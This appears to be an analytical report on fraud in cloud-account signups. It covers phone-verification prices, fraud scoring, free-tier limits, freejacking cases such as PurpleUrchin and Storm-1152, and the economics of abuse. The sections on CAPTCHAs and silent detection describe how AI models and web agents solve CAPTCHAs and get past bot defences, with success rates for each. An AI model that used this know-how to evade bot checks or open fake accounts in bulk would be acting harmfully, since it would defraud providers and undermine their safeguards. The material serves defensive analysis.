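Limits can also inconvenience honest people, because families share phones. NIST says public services should let several people register the same phone, although they may cap the total to prevent large-scale fraud. A cap of about three would probably satisfy most households and still remove the bulk discount at those prices. At the higher US prices of 2025, though, Maleki and colleagues find that only a limit of one would remove it.

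### What a verified number costs

The best recent price data comes from the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI). It tracks vendors who receive verification codes on their own SIM cards or virtual numbers and sell the codes to others. According to COTSI's *Methodology*, the researchers found 17 vendors, ranked them by web traffic and built the index from a few of the larger ones that publish both price and stock. A program collects this data daily and averages the prices, giving more weight to those with more stock. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025), which introduced the index, covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

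The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025. A verification cost $4.93 with a Japanese number and $3.24 with an Australian one, but $0.26 with an American, $0.10 with a British and $0.08 with a Russian one. The worldwide average for Amazon was $0.12. COTSI tracks AWS and Google Firebase, but the university's summary gives no separate price for them or for Microsoft. The Amazon figure may mostly reflect shopping accounts, so it is only a rough guide to AWS.

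Prices also vary a lot between platforms. The Jerusalem Post reported that a US number cost about $3 for WhatsApp and 8 cents for X. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-wrote the study, told the newspaper that stricter vetting might explain the high prices for messaging apps. Demand also affects prices, but a cloud provider could reasonably track the price of its own verifications to gauge how well its defences are working. Thomas and colleagues recommended much the same in 2014.

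A cheap phone verification bought from a vendor may not work. When the Cambridge team tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. The team attributed much of the gap to virtual numbers, which often carry data that reveals their origin. Numbers on physical SIM cards from ordinary carriers are much harder to distinguish from a normal customer's, so a line-type lookup mainly blocks the cheaper numbers.

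Some websites also offer phone numbers for free and publish every text those numbers receive. Moreno, Matic and colleagues (2023), in *Your Code is 0000*, collected 70.95 million messages to 17,141 such numbers over about a year. Nearly 80% of the messages contained a one-time code or single-use link, up from 67.6% in a 2018 study. Amazon was among the senders. The messages don't show what people did with the accounts, and some people will have wanted only privacy. A provider can collect these public numbers and refuse them, but the list needs constant updating because the sites change. Half of the 29 sites had dropped out of the researchers' search results 18 months later.

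Paid verifications cost roughly what they did a decade ago. In 2013–14 a code cost about $0.14, and a thousand phone-verified Google accounts sold for between $85 and $500. A verification now averages $0.26 with a US number and $0.10 with a British one. The comparison is inexact because the older study priced Google accounts, while the Cambridge averages cover hundreds of platforms. Still, the prices show no sign that ten years of better filtering have made numbers scarce.

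### The cost of a thousand accounts

Suppose someone opens 1,000 accounts to collect a free credit of $200 on each, a typical offer from large providers, for a total face value of $200,000. The table uses Cambridge's country averages to show what the phone checks would cost the abuser and what share of the credit they would have to turn into money to recover that cost.

| Country of the numbers | Cost of 1,000 verifications | Break-even share of the credit |
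|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4,930 | 2.5% |
| Australia | $3,240 | 1.6% |
| US | $260 | 0.13% |
| UK | $100 | 0.05% |
| Russia | $80 | 0.04% |

Abusers don't get the full $200,000, because mining cryptocurrency on rented servers earns far less than the servers cost to rent, and the provider will close many of the accounts early. If abusers recover 5% of the credit they use, and the provider closes nine accounts in ten before they have used any, each account brings in $1 on average. That is well above the price of a US number but below the price of a Japanese one. If only 21% of the US numbers worked and the abuser had to pay for the failures too, each verified account would cost $1.24 and the scheme would lose money.

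The 5% and the nine in ten are invented, but the pattern should hold for other plausible values. A phone check alone is far too cheap to deter anyone from taking $200. It starts to matter once other defences have cut the takings to about a dollar. The type of number a provider accepts can then determine whether abuse is profitable. Even a cost of $4.93 would not deter someone who wants a single account for a serious purpose.

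### From a number to a person

The phone number leads to a carrier, which may know who bought the SIM card. Many countries require carriers to record the identity of anyone who buys a prepaid SIM. Webroot, a security company, said the spread of these laws made phone checks popular among websites. Other countries, including the UK and the US, have generally let people buy one with cash and no identification.

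Cambridge attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules. The ID rules can't be the whole explanation, because Russia and Indonesia also require registration and their numbers are among the cheapest in the index. One weakness of registration is that the registered buyer may not be the user. Lrytas' *Nauja sukčių schema* (2026) reports a warning from Darius Povilaitis, head of cybersecurity at the carrier Telia, that criminals in Lithuania are recruiting young people through TikTok and Snapchat to register SIM cards in their own names for a few euros. The SIM card is then registered to a real person who may know nothing about the cloud account.

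Laws aimed at the vendors have had mixed results. Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, and by September 2025 the vendors had stopped offering Russian numbers, but they still sold numbers from other countries. In April 2025, the UK passed a law against SIM farms, which are banks of SIM cards that receive codes in bulk. The law had not taken effect when Cambridge published its findings that December. *The new threat from Russia and China is in your mobile phone* (2026) found Russian and Chinese firms still offering temporary UK numbers that September, including for accounts with Amazon.

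Even an accurate subscriber record stays with the carrier, just as a cardholder's file stays with the bank. Investigators can usually get the record through legal process, but they may need another government's help if the carrier is abroad. If someone used the number for only an hour, it may also have a different subscriber by the time investigators get the record.

The provider can pay to check the customer's name. Twilio sells an "identity match" that compares what the customer typed with authoritative sources, at a base price of $0.10 per request. This comes closer to verifying identity than sending a code does, but it would still approve a customer who used someone else's SIM card and typed that person's name.

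### What an email address adds

An email code proves no more than a phone code, and an email address costs much less. In the Google study, 1,000 email accounts sold for $5 to $8. NIST does not count a code that confirms an email address as authentication. The address can be more useful than the code because it has an email reputation, which is a judgement based on its age, its domain and any link to past fraud.

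A new free webmail address is very weak evidence for or against fraud, since millions of honest people have one too. An address from a disposable email service is a stronger warning sign, though some people use these services for privacy.

An address at a company's own domain is more informative. If Ravi signs up with an address at Kestrel Analytics' domain, somebody who controls that domain has probably given him a mailbox. If the domain has also hosted the company's website for years, the provider has decent evidence that he is connected to a working business, but not that he is authorized to sign contracts for it. The domain's age matters because anyone can register a similar-looking name for around ten dollars. AWS also recommends that companies sign up with a distribution list, such as a shared address for the IT department. Entering the correct code then shows only that somebody on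 the list read it.

An existing Google or Microsoft account with years of history is probably the best of these for telling a normal customer from a bulk signup. Within a month, Google disabled 68% of the first batch of accounts that Thomas and colleagues bought, so an account that has lasted for years is less likely to be fake. But the history is mainly useful to the company that holds it. Microsoft can check its own records when a longstanding user opens an Azure account, while AWS normally receives only a name and an email address when it accepts a Google login. Thieves also take over old accounts, which still have their good history.

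### Inflated message fees and refused customers

In "SMS pumping", fraudsters request large numbers of codes only to make money from the delivery fees that the provider pays. They use phone numbers for which they receive a share of each fee. Prove, which sells phone-based identity checks and so has a commercial interest in the problem, gives the illustrative example of a platform that sends 10 million codes a month, 15% of them fraudulent. At $0.08 to $0.15 per message, the platform would lose $120,000 to $225,000 a month. The problem was already known in 2016, when Pindrop's *Making Money by Abusing Phone-Based 2S Verification* described how the researcher Arne Swinnen had shown that premium-rate numbers could have cost Facebook, Microsoft and Google thousands of dollars.

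The signs are a surge of code requests for numbers in one country or on one carrier, with very few of the codes entered. Providers can limit requests or stop sending codes to countries where they do no business, one of the defences in Twilio's *Verification and identity*. Blocking a country is harder for a cloud company that wants customers everywhere.

Legitimate verification messages can also be expensive. A price calculator from Plivo, a messaging company, puts 100,000 verifications to Russian numbers at $61,480 through Plivo or $75,960 through Twilio, or 61 to 76 cents each. The vendors in the Cambridge study charged 8 cents for a Russian verification. At those prices, a provider would pay roughly eight times as much to send a code as an abuser would pay to receive it.

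The other drawback is that providers reject some honest people's numbers. In *Can't sign up for Azure*, a forum user complains that Microsoft rejected a mobile number they had used for 16 years because it was classed as VoIP. Another user had the same problem until the phone company filled in a missing name on the customer's profile, which suggests that the carrier's data was at fault. In *Phone verification issue during signup*, a user in India posted an Azure error whose code includes the words "Risk Rejection", so Azure may refuse a number because of a wider fraud score even when the line type is fine. If a business with an internet phone system follows AWS's advice to use a company number, Azure will refuse that number.

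NIST requires services that follow its rules to offer an alternative to people who can't receive codes by phone. Azure will call instead of texting, but a customer whose country is missing from Microsoft's list of dialling codes can't sign up. In *Azure Account Creation Fails*, support staff offered to have an account review team manually unblock the number of a customer in the Philippines, once the customer had sent them the number and an email address in a private message.

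## Detecting bots and scoring the signup

While a customer types in her phone number and card details, the provider collects other information that she never enters. Her browser sends some of it when it loads the page. The provider combines this information with the results of the contact and payment checks to produce a fraud score, an estimate of how likely the signup is to be fraudulent, and uses the score to decide whether to accept the signup.

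### Signals the customer never types

The provider sees the customer's network address before the page loads. It can look up who runs the network and whether it serves homes, phones, offices or data centres. Few people browse from a data centre, so an address there may mean that a program on a rented server is filling in the form, or that the customer uses a VPN, which routes her traffic through another company's network. Stripe treats several signups from one address or network within a short time as a strong sign that they share infrastructure.

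Code on the page then reads traits such as screen size, fonts, time zone and number of processor cores. Together these form a device fingerprint, which lets the provider recognise a returning machine even if its owner has a new email address. Unrelated users have identical fingerprints more often than Stripe suggests when it calls such matches rare. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) recorded 56 students using their own computers, and the most common fingerprint accounted for an eighth of the sessions, too many to have come from one student. The researchers left out some identifying details for privacy, so a commercial fingerprint would probably tell more of the students apart. Even so, a company that buys hundreds of the same laptop is likely to cause some false matches.

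The page can also record typing, scrolling and mouse movements. People type unevenly and correct their mistakes, while software may fill in the whole form faster than a person could read it. According to Stripe, after signup abusers often go straight to a product's most valuable feature within seconds, while legitimate users typically explore the product.

Mismatches between the countries of the card, phone number and network address also count toward the signup's score. Honest travellers cause some of these mismatches, but mismatches are probably more common among people using someone else's card.

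Links to accounts that the provider has already closed may be the most useful signals. A new trial that starts just after an old one expires, on the same device, is probably the same person starting again. Microsoft says its central fraud team uses graph neural networks, which learn from the connections between records as well as the records themselves. It doesn't say which records it connects or how often the models are wrong. Connections should help most with what Microsoft calls micro-fraud. The example it gives resellers is abuse of student offers, where each claim is small and looks insignificant on its own.

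### How weak signals add up

Suppose Ravi, the engineer at Kestrel Analytics, opens the company's cloud account from a hotel in Lisbon. He pays with a Singaporean card and connects through the company VPN, which exits through a German data centre. His laptop used to belong to a colleague whose trial account the provider closed over an unpaid bill.

Suppose also that 5% of the signups that get this far are abusive. Before looking at Ravi's details, the provider should put the odds that his signup is abusive at 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. It then multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio for each signal, which is how many times more common the signal is among abusive signups than among honest ones. If 30% of abusive signups and 6% of honest ones come from data-centre addresses, the ratio for that signal is 5. With three signals:

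odds after = odds before × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ratio 3

| What the provider has seen | Likelihood ratio | Odds of abuse | Probability of abuse | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual yet | – | 1 to 19 | 5% | Approve |
| Data-centre address | 5 | 5 to 19 | 21% | Challenge, for instance with a CAPTCHA |
| Card and address from different countries | 4 | 20 to 19 | 51% | Limit what the account can use, or send it to a human reviewer |
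| Device last seen on a closed account | 10 | 200 to 19 | 91% | Reject |

All the ratios are invented, but they show how three signals that are each weak evidence can together get an honest engineer refused. About nine of every 100 signups with all three signals would be honest.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the signals are independent, but here they are not, because Ravi's VPN explains both the data-centre address and most of the mismatch with his card. If the mismatch is only 1.5 times as common among abusive signups once the provider allows for the VPN, the final probability falls from 91% to 80%. A signal can also count in the customer's favour. If Ravi's email address is at a domain that has hosted Kestrel's website for years, that signal might have a ratio of 0.2, which would lower the probability from 80% to 44%.

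The result also depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all signups that are abusive. Microsoft received 15.9 billion account-creation requests in the first half of 2025, and more than 90% came from bots, according to Practical 365's summary of Microsoft's 2025 defence report. At a base rate of 90%, a data-centre address alone would raise the probability of abuse to 98%, compared with 21% in Ravi's case. A provider therefore needs one base rate for raw requests and another for people who have already passed a card check.

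Stripe recommends extra checks only for customers whose risk passes a threshold, so that most people never see them. A provider's thresholds depend on what each kind of mistake costs it.

### How AI models do on CAPTCHAs

Doubtful signups usually get a CAPTCHA. AI models have become much better at solving these, but in *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) every model still fell well short of people, who solved 93.3% of puzzles across 20 modern types. The paper left out distorted text and simple image sorting because ordinary software could already solve them. By then, criminals such as PurpleUrchin, a group that mined cryptocurrency on free cloud accounts, had also automated some CAPTCHAs.

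About a year later, *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten types of puzzle. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90% on clean pages, 79% on pages with distracting content and 62% on harder versions of five of the puzzle types. GPT-5.4 solved 70% on clean pages but only 37% of the harder versions. Four of the eight models transcribed distorted text perfectly. The two studies used different puzzles, so they don't give an exact rate of progress. Models released since then probably do better.

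Song and colleagues then checked how the models had reached their answers on eight types of puzzle, for example whether they had dragged a slider plausibly. Opus had solved 88% of these puzzles when only the answer counted, but passed 24% when its actions counted too. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 45%. The way a visitor solves a puzzle is now better evidence of whether the visitor is human than the solution is.

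Even a pass rate of 24% may be good enough for an abuser. A bot would need about four attempts on average to pass, which takes little effort unless the provider limits retries or counts failures against the signup.

### Tests of silent detection

Many websites now try to recognise bots without showing a puzzle. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) set up trap websites with different defences and sent six AI web agents and several older tools to them. The agents and tools made about 1,400 visits in January and February 2026. The defences included two CAPTCHA systems, a computing task for the visitor's machine to complete, and free tools from Cloudflare, which protects over a fifth of all websites. Two agents, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, got past every defence when they ran on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 model.

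Some agents offer a "stealth" mode, but it often made them easier to detect, partly because the altered browser settings contradicted one another.

The study also shows that network addresses can be an unreliable way to detect bots. One Cloudflare tool let through simple download programs that identified themselves as such. The researchers think it did so because the requests came from a university network with a good reputation. The cloud version of an agent called BrowserUse used addresses on 35 networks, and a reputation service classed only 2% of them as data-centre addresses, compared with 98% in the agent's stealth mode.

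Fayolle and colleagues could still distinguish every agent from a person by combining network, connection and browser traits. But all their human visits came from two laptops in one place, and visits from the general public would vary much more.

Wang and colleagues had a broader human sample and also measured behaviour. They ran seven agents about 1,000 times each on three tasks (booking a flight, shopping and posting on a forum), and the students did the same tasks. The researchers then trained a program to sort the visits and graded it with an F1 score, which penalises both missed detections and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect result. The program scored 0.82 using browser traits alone and 0.999 using behaviour. None of the agents moved the mouse pointer continuously; it appeared where they clicked.

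The program scored only 0.63 to 0.80 using behaviour alone on a task it had not seen in training, but at least 0.93 when it also used browser traits. Cloud providers have an advantage over most websites because every new customer fills in much the same form, which they can use for training. But the combined method needed about a minute of activity to reach its best accuracy, and a customer who signs up with an existing Google login may finish sooner.

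Cloudflare's free tools fully blocked only one of the seven agents, Manus, which is on Cloudflare's list of bots that identify themselves. Large cloud providers presumably use stronger tools, but they don't publish comparable tests.

### When the customer sends an agent

Even with a perfect bot detector, a provider would still have to decide how to treat bots that honest customers send. As AWS's signup tool for agents brings in more of these bots, automation becomes weaker evidence of abuse. Suppose software completes 60% of abusive signups and 1% of honest ones. Automation then has a likelihood ratio of 60, which makes it strong evidence of abuse. If software comes to complete 20% of honest signups, the ratio falls to 3, which is lower than the ratio for Ravi's VPN.

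Agents also make device fingerprints less reliable. Some run on their maker's servers instead of the customer's computer, and Manus showed the same fingerprint in 97% of Wang and colleagues' trials. A thousand unrelated Manus users could therefore look like one person with a thousand accounts, and banning one would link the rest to a banned device. Claude for Chrome, by contrast, runs in the customer's own browser and has the customer's own network address.

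One proposed solution is Web Bot Auth, in which an agent adds a cryptographic signature to its requests so that a website can confirm which agent it is. Wang and colleagues point out that signing is voluntary and that several of the agents they tested don't do it. A signature also identifies the agent but not the person using it. A cloud provider mainly needs to know whom the agent is acting for and how many accounts that person already has. A payment card or a long-standing login is better evidence of that than any test of whether the visitor is human.

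Blocking agents by accident can cause trouble too. In Fayolle and colleagues' tests, Turnstile, Cloudflare's alternative to a CAPTCHA, left ChatGPT Agent waiting indefinitely without ever refusing it. The agent either gave up or looked for another way in. An honest customer's agent that gets no clear answer from a check could therefore start to behave like an attacker's.

### Storm-1152

The best-documented case of mass fake signups involves a group in Vietnam that Microsoft calls Storm-1152. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting the gateway services to cybercrime*, the group created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts for sale and earned millions of dollars. Its customers included Octo Tempest, an extortion group also known as Scattered Spider.

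When a visitor passes a CAPTCHA, the website issues a short-lived token as proof. Microsoft's *Bold action against fraud* describes how the group Storm-1152 used bots to collect these tokens in bulk and sold them to people who wanted to create accounts. The group later used the tokens to create accounts and sold the accounts instead. It operated openly, with a public website, video tutorials and customer support.

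These were mostly Outlook and Hotmail email accounts, not Azure accounts. They still matter for cloud signup because a buyer can use a Microsoft account to complete the first step of Azure's free offer, but must still pass the phone and card checks.

In December 2023, Microsoft obtained a court order and seized the group's websites, and signup traffic fell by about 60%. The group returned the next month with a new site, RockCAPTCHA, which Microsoft seized in July 2024 after its law firm, Cahill (2024), won a second injunction. According to CyberScoop's *Microsoft seizes domain used by Vietnamese group to sell fake accounts, services*, the group had been creating about a million accounts a week before the first seizure, but only about a million in total in the seven months after it, a drop of roughly 97%. The earlier rate is hard to reconcile with the headline total of 750 million accounts,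 which would take more than 14 years to create at a million a week. Either the group had once worked much faster or the two figures count different things.

The three defendants never appeared in court, though Microsoft had notified them of the case by publishing it online and emailing addresses they had given to their service providers. On 29 August 2024, a judge signed the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *[Proposed] Order for Default Judgment and Permanent Injunction*, which bans them from using bots on Microsoft's systems or opening accounts under fictitious names. A US court can't easily enforce the ban in Vietnam, so the useful part of the order is probably its instructions to American companies to keep the sites offline. One of those companies is Vultr, a cloud provider that had hosted the CAPTCHA sites, so the sellers of fake accounts were cloud customers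 themselves.

### What Microsoft's totals cover

Between April 2024 and April 2025, Microsoft blocked about 1.6 million bot signup attempts per hour and stopped $4 billion in fraud attempts. Neither figure is specific to Azure. Microsoft (2026) describes the blocked signups as attempts to create fake accounts on "Microsoft services", which include free email. The $4 billion covers fraud and scam attempts against Microsoft and its customers, both consumers and businesses, so much of it may be unrelated to signup. Microsoft doesn't explain how it put a dollar value on failed attempts.

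The signup figure comes to about 14 billion attempts a year, more than the number of people alive. Each attempt counts separately, so a bot that tries a thousand times adds a thousand to the total. A better filter could reduce the total if abusers gave up sooner.

The figure is also hard to reconcile with Microsoft's defence report. If bots made 90% of the 15.9 billion requests in the first half of 2025, they made about 3.3 million an hour, twice as many as Microsoft says it blocked. This doesn't mean that half of them got through, because the periods only partly overlap and many requests may have failed or stopped partway without Microsoft counting them as blocked.

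The totals don't include how many bad accounts got through or how many honest people Microsoft turned away, so they don't show how well the checks work. The Storm-1152 case gives some indication of the first number. Microsoft says that it or its partners later identified at least 60% of signups as abusive, and that it then suspended them. Those accounts must have passed the signup checks, so for part of 2023, more than half of the new Microsoft accounts that passed a CAPTCHA may have been fake.

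### What a score shows about identity

Fraud scores are based on what a signup has in common with other signups and how much it differs from those of ordinary customers. A provider can use them to find that one laptop has opened six accounts, but not to find out who owns the laptop.

Microsoft says its Digital Fingerprinting technology ties malicious behaviour to "specific individuals". A fingerprint can link one session to others, but it identifies a person by name only if one of those sessions includes a reliable name. Microsoft and its CAPTCHA supplier, Arkose Labs, did name the people behind Storm-1152, but by investigating social media pages and payment records.

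Scoring works much better against someone who needs a thousand accounts than against someone who needs one. For Joanne Pike, the cardholder in Leeds, it would help in one of the two bad cases. A thief with her card details would probably have a different device and network from hers, and might stand out. But when Joanne opens an account for the front company, she uses her own laptop, broadband, phone and card, and types like a person, so her score would be as low as if the account were for her photographs.

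### Customers refused by mistake

Some honest people are more likely than others to be false positives. Travellers and VPN users have mismatched locations, and staff at large companies have identical laptops. People who use a screen reader or only a keyboard may never move a mouse, and a lack of mouse movement was one of the clearest signs of an agent in Wang and colleagues' study. All the people in that study were undergraduates, so its near-perfect results may not hold for older or disabled customers.

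The harm can also spread to other companies. In March 2023, fake Outlook and Hotmail accounts overwhelmed the free trials of one of Microsoft's large customers, which then blocked all new signups from Outlook and Hotmail addresses. The block stopped the fake accounts but also shut out legitimate users of those services.

Providers can't easily measure how many good customers they reject, because they never see how those customers would have used their accounts. One solution is to admit a small random sample of the signups that the system would have rejected, tightly limit what they can use, and see how many turn out to be good customers. The provider will lose some money to abuse, but without the sample, a model that learns from past decisions may keep repeating the same errors.

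Customers who are refused rarely learn why. The "Risk Rejection" code that Azure showed the user in India did not indicate whether the problem was the phone, the card or the network. Providers could at least tell customers that they failed an automated risk check and where to ask for a review, which would not help abusers much.

The existing routes of appeal are informal. Someone refused at signup has no account to contact support with, which may be why so many complaints, like the one from the Azure customer in the Philippines, appear on public forums. EU data protection law gives people a right to human review of some fully automated decisions that significantly affect them, but it is unclear whether being refused a cloud account is significant enough. Companies have a better option. If the form refuses Ravi, Kestrel can call the provider's sales team, who will want its business.

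## Limiting what free and new accounts can do

A provider that is unsure about Ravi can give him a limited account instead of refusing him or trusting him fully. The limit reduces the loss from a wrong guess, even though the provider knows no more about him. Suppose the provider puts the chance that he is an abuser at 50%. If the account can use at most $20 of computing before somebody reviews it, the expected loss is $10, compared with $2,500 for an account that could run up a $5,000 bill.

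Large providers restrict free accounts heavily and give new paying customers lower limits than established ones. Most of these limits apply per account, so someone with a thousand accounts gets a thousand times the allowance. The limits therefore work only if the provider also checks for repeat signups.

### What the free offers include

Google Cloud's free trial has the usual restrictions. New customers get a $300 credit to spend within 90 days. During the trial, according to Google Cloud, they can't add GPUs (graphics chips that also run AI models) to their virtual machines, request higher quotas or create machines from Windows Server images. The trial contract also limits them to eight processor cores at a time and bans cryptocurrency mining. The contract, last modified in May 2024, still lists the credit as $150 plus another $150 on upgrading.

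The credit caps how much a customer can use in total, and the core limit and GPU ban cap how fast they can spend the credit, which gives Google more time to notice abuse.

AWS gives new customers $100 in credit and up to $100 more for trying particular services. Its free plan excludes services that AWS says would "immediately consume" the whole credit. Azure's offer expires sooner, and Oracle's includes a small allowance that never expires.

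| Provider | Credit | Main restrictions | Mining | When the trial ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | $300 for 90 days | Eight cores at once; no GPUs, quota increases or Windows Server images | Banned | Google stops everything and deletes it after 30 more days |
| AWS free plan | $100 to $200; plan lasts up to six months | No services that could use up the credit at once | Banned in the terms for older offers; not mentioned in the current free-tier terms | AWS closes the account and deletes it after 90 more days |
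| Microsoft Azure | $200 for 30 days | No quota increases; no third-party or marketplace products | Banned | The customer must upgrade to continue |
| Oracle | $300 for 30 days | Up to eight instances and 5 TB of storage | Not mentioned in the FAQ | The "Always Free" allowance continues |

A mining ban lets the provider close an account without arguing about it, though it doesn't physically stop anyone from mining. In its terms for older offers, AWS (2025) also reserves the right to charge miners standard rates, but this is worth little if the card was stolen.

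### What changes when a customer upgrades

On Google Cloud, a trial customer clicks "Activate" and confirms. She can then use GPUs, the marketplace and other companies' AI models, and Google bills her for anything the credit doesn't cover. The steps on AWS are similar. Neither company lists an identity check in these steps, although an AWS customer who signed up without a card must add a card.

When a customer upgrades, Azure asks for a payment method if the account has none. Microsoft's *Upgrade your Azure free account or Azure for Students Starter account* says the customer might also have to complete another contact check by entering a phone number "to verify your identity".

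Oracle seems to be the strictest of the four. Its *OCI Billing and Usage* (2023) describes a $100 charge to customers' cards when they upgrade. Oracle seems to have continued this practice, since Rutwik (2026) reported a broadly similar charge of ₹9,960 in *Payment debited but PAYG upgrade failed*. Oracle says paid accounts need no prepayment, so the charge is probably a tougher card test than the usual $1 hold, not a deposit.

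Oracle also refuses some upgrades. In *Unable to upgrade to PAYG*, a customer whose card Oracle had already verified quotes an error message listing common causes, including prepaid cards and "intentionally or unintentionally masking one's location or identity". A company VPN like Ravi's would also mask his location, although the wording sounds like an identity check.

So none of the four lists an identity document among its ordinary upgrade steps, even though a bad customer can cost much more after upgrading. Upgrading doesn't remove every limit at once, which would be reckless without an identity document.

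### Starting quotas

A quota is a cap on how much of a resource an account may use. By default, Microsoft limits an Azure subscription to 20 processor cores per region "for security", or 350 for customers with an Enterprise Agreement. Because the cap applies to each region separately, a customer with the 20-core limit who can use ten regions could run 200 cores.

Providers give different reasons for these quotas. Microsoft's *Capacity limits in Azure Lab Services* says its initial limits are partly "to mitigate fraud". AWS says quotas help new customers increase their activity gradually and avoid large, unexpected bills. Google Cloud says they protect other users from sudden spikes in demand. The same quota can serve all three purposes. If a thief takes over a customer's account, for example, the quota limits the bill the thief can run up.

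Quotas are often tightest on the hardware and services that abusers can most easily turn into money. According to a guide by TU Delft, a Dutch university, AWS's quota for one family of GPU servers starts at zero, and AWS usually handles requests for more within a working day. AI models are also restricted. *Free trials get $200 but have a 0-quota limit on LLMs* (Patel, 2026) describes an Azure trial with the full credit available but no permission to run a language model. A developer's post, *Are You Struggling With Amazon Bedrock’s Ultra-Low Quotas on New AWS Accounts?*, reports limits as low as two requests a minute.

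The restrictions on AI models make sense because model access is probably easier to resell than ordinary computing. A miner turns a dollar of credit into a few cents of cryptocurrency, while someone reselling model access might get half the official price.

Upgrading doesn't automatically raise these quotas. On Azure, it removes the spending limit but leaves the core quota unchanged, so the customer has to ask for more, according to a volunteer moderator in *Upgraded my Azure subscription from trial to pay-as-you-go* (2025). AWS advises customers to use at least 90% of some quotas before asking for an increase, and Google says quotas may rise as a customer uses more. By then the provider has seen some of the customer's usage and perhaps a few paid bills, which probably predict future payment better than the information collected at signup.

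### From a conference demonstration to PurpleUrchin

Security researchers showed the weakness of free trials long before criminals exploited it on a large scale. eWeek's *How to Prevent Automated Cloud Fraud* (2014) reported on a session by the company Bishop Fox at the Black Hat security conference. Rob Ragan and colleagues had written software that opened free accounts automatically, and had combined them into a botnet, a network of machines under one person's control. Two-thirds of the services Ragan looked at checked only an email address before granting a trial. He wanted providers to make automated signups "cost more than it's worth", though he didn't expect them to stop the practice completely.

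Freejacking means abusing free or trial accounts in bulk for their computing power, usually to mine cryptocurrency. Miners earn coins by having computers perform huge numbers of calculations. They normally pay for the hardware and electricity themselves, but freejackers leave those costs to the provider.

The best-documented case is PurpleUrchin, a group that ran cryptocurrency miners on free accounts at GitHub, Heroku and Buddy, services that build, test or host customers' software. Like AWS, these services let strangers run code for free, though they don't rent out bare servers. *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions* (Morin, 2022), written for the security company Sysdig, reports more than 30 GitHub accounts, 2,000 Heroku accounts and 900 Buddy accounts. Each GitHub account came with 2,000 free minutes a month, or about 33 hours.

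The coins were obscure and worth so little that Sysdig wondered whether money was the only motive. Morin suggested that the group might be practicing for more valuable coins, trying to gain majority control of a small currency, or distracting attention from something else.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources* in January 2023. It analysed more than 250 GB of the group's data and found that the group had automated trading of its coins across several exchanges, which makes ordinary profit look like a more likely motive. Unit 42 calls the group Automated Libra, places it in South Africa and traces its activity back to August 2019.

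The operation was also far larger than Sysdig had seen. Unit 42 counted more than 130,000 accounts across several platforms, including 100,723 on Heroku. Its monthly chart of GitHub accounts shows a steep rise in November 2022 compared with September and October, and at the peak that month the group was opening three to five a minute.

At that pace, the group could have opened all of the roughly 30,000 accounts outside Heroku within a week. Either it worked in short bursts or it opened many accounts that Unit 42 didn't find, and Unit 42 warns that its GitHub count is incomplete. The peak came after Sysdig published its findings on 25 October, so publicity evidently didn't stop the group.

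PurpleUrchin also went beyond free allowances. Unit 42 found accounts with unpaid bills and has "high confidence" that the group created some accounts with fake profiles and card details. It calls this "Play and Run", because the group used the computing and left before the bill arrived. One of the largest unpaid balances it found was $190, though it suspects others were much larger. Free-tier limits don't help once an account can run up a bill, so the provider has to rely on quotas and collecting money early.

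The platforms mostly responded by making free accounts harder to open. According to Morin, earlier abuse had already led many software-building services to add CAPTCHAs or require a card, and PurpleUrchin got past several of these defences. Some of the group's GitHub repositories disappeared while Sysdig was watching, but Sysdig couldn't tell whether GitHub or the group had removed them. Heroku went furthest and ended its free plans in November 2022. It had announced the change in August, before either report came out, citing the effort it was spending on fraud and abuse.

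### Free course accounts on Vertex AI

Limits on a free trial don't help if people can get free computing another way. *Google's Vertex AI Platform Gets Freejacked* (Clark, 2023) describes an attacker, probably in Indonesia, who signed up for free courses on the teaching website Coursera that included free access to Google Cloud and to Vertex AI, its platform for building AI systems. The attacker used automation to create fake accounts and started dozens of mining machines on each.

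The attacker's software started three six-core machines in each of several regions, or 18 cores per region, so the course accounts evidently didn't have the eight-core limit of Google's ordinary trial. Clark says the machines came with GPUs, but the published setup requests only processor cores and memory, so it is unclear whether the attacker had any. A provider that offers free access through schools, partners or events should check that its usual limits apply there too.

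### What a free account is worth to a miner

Sysdig's estimates imply that the mining group PurpleUrchin would earn about two cents from each free GitHub account. Morin calculated that the group would need several thousand accounts to earn $137, and that those accounts would use about $103,000 of GitHub's resources. At Sysdig's estimate of $15 per account per month, that is about 6,900 accounts.

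When an account earns only two cents a month, even a very cheap check matters. The cheapest phone verification in the Cambridge price data would have cost the group eight cents, four times what an account earned in a month. Accounts on Vertex AI earned far more. Clark estimates that each machine earned a dollar or two before the trial ran out, so an account with two dozen machines would have brought in $24 to $48.

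The provider loses much more than the miner gains, but how much more is uncertain. Clark says, based on PurpleUrchin, that $1 of profit for the miner can cost the provider $53, while Morin's figures imply a cost of about $750. Morin used the price paying customers would have been charged, which overstates the loss if the machines would otherwise have been idle. On either estimate, it is worth it for a provider to spend more on preventing freejacking than freejackers make from it.

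Figures from leaf.cloud, a small cloud company, can help in choosing a limit. In *Why charge a deposit on a free cloud trial?*, which seems to date from about 2021, the company calculates that a server with six virtual cores could mine at most $3.48 of the cryptocurrency Monero a month, or 58 cents per core. The table applies this rate to other limits and uses Clark's estimate that mining on a GPU is roughly six times as productive as mining on a similar processor.

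| What the account can run | Miner's income in 3 days | Miner's income in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 8 cores, as in Google's trial | $0.46 | $4.64 |
| 20 cores, Azure's default in one region | $1.16 | $11.61 |
| 8 cores' worth of GPU mining, at six times the income | $2.79 | $27.86 |

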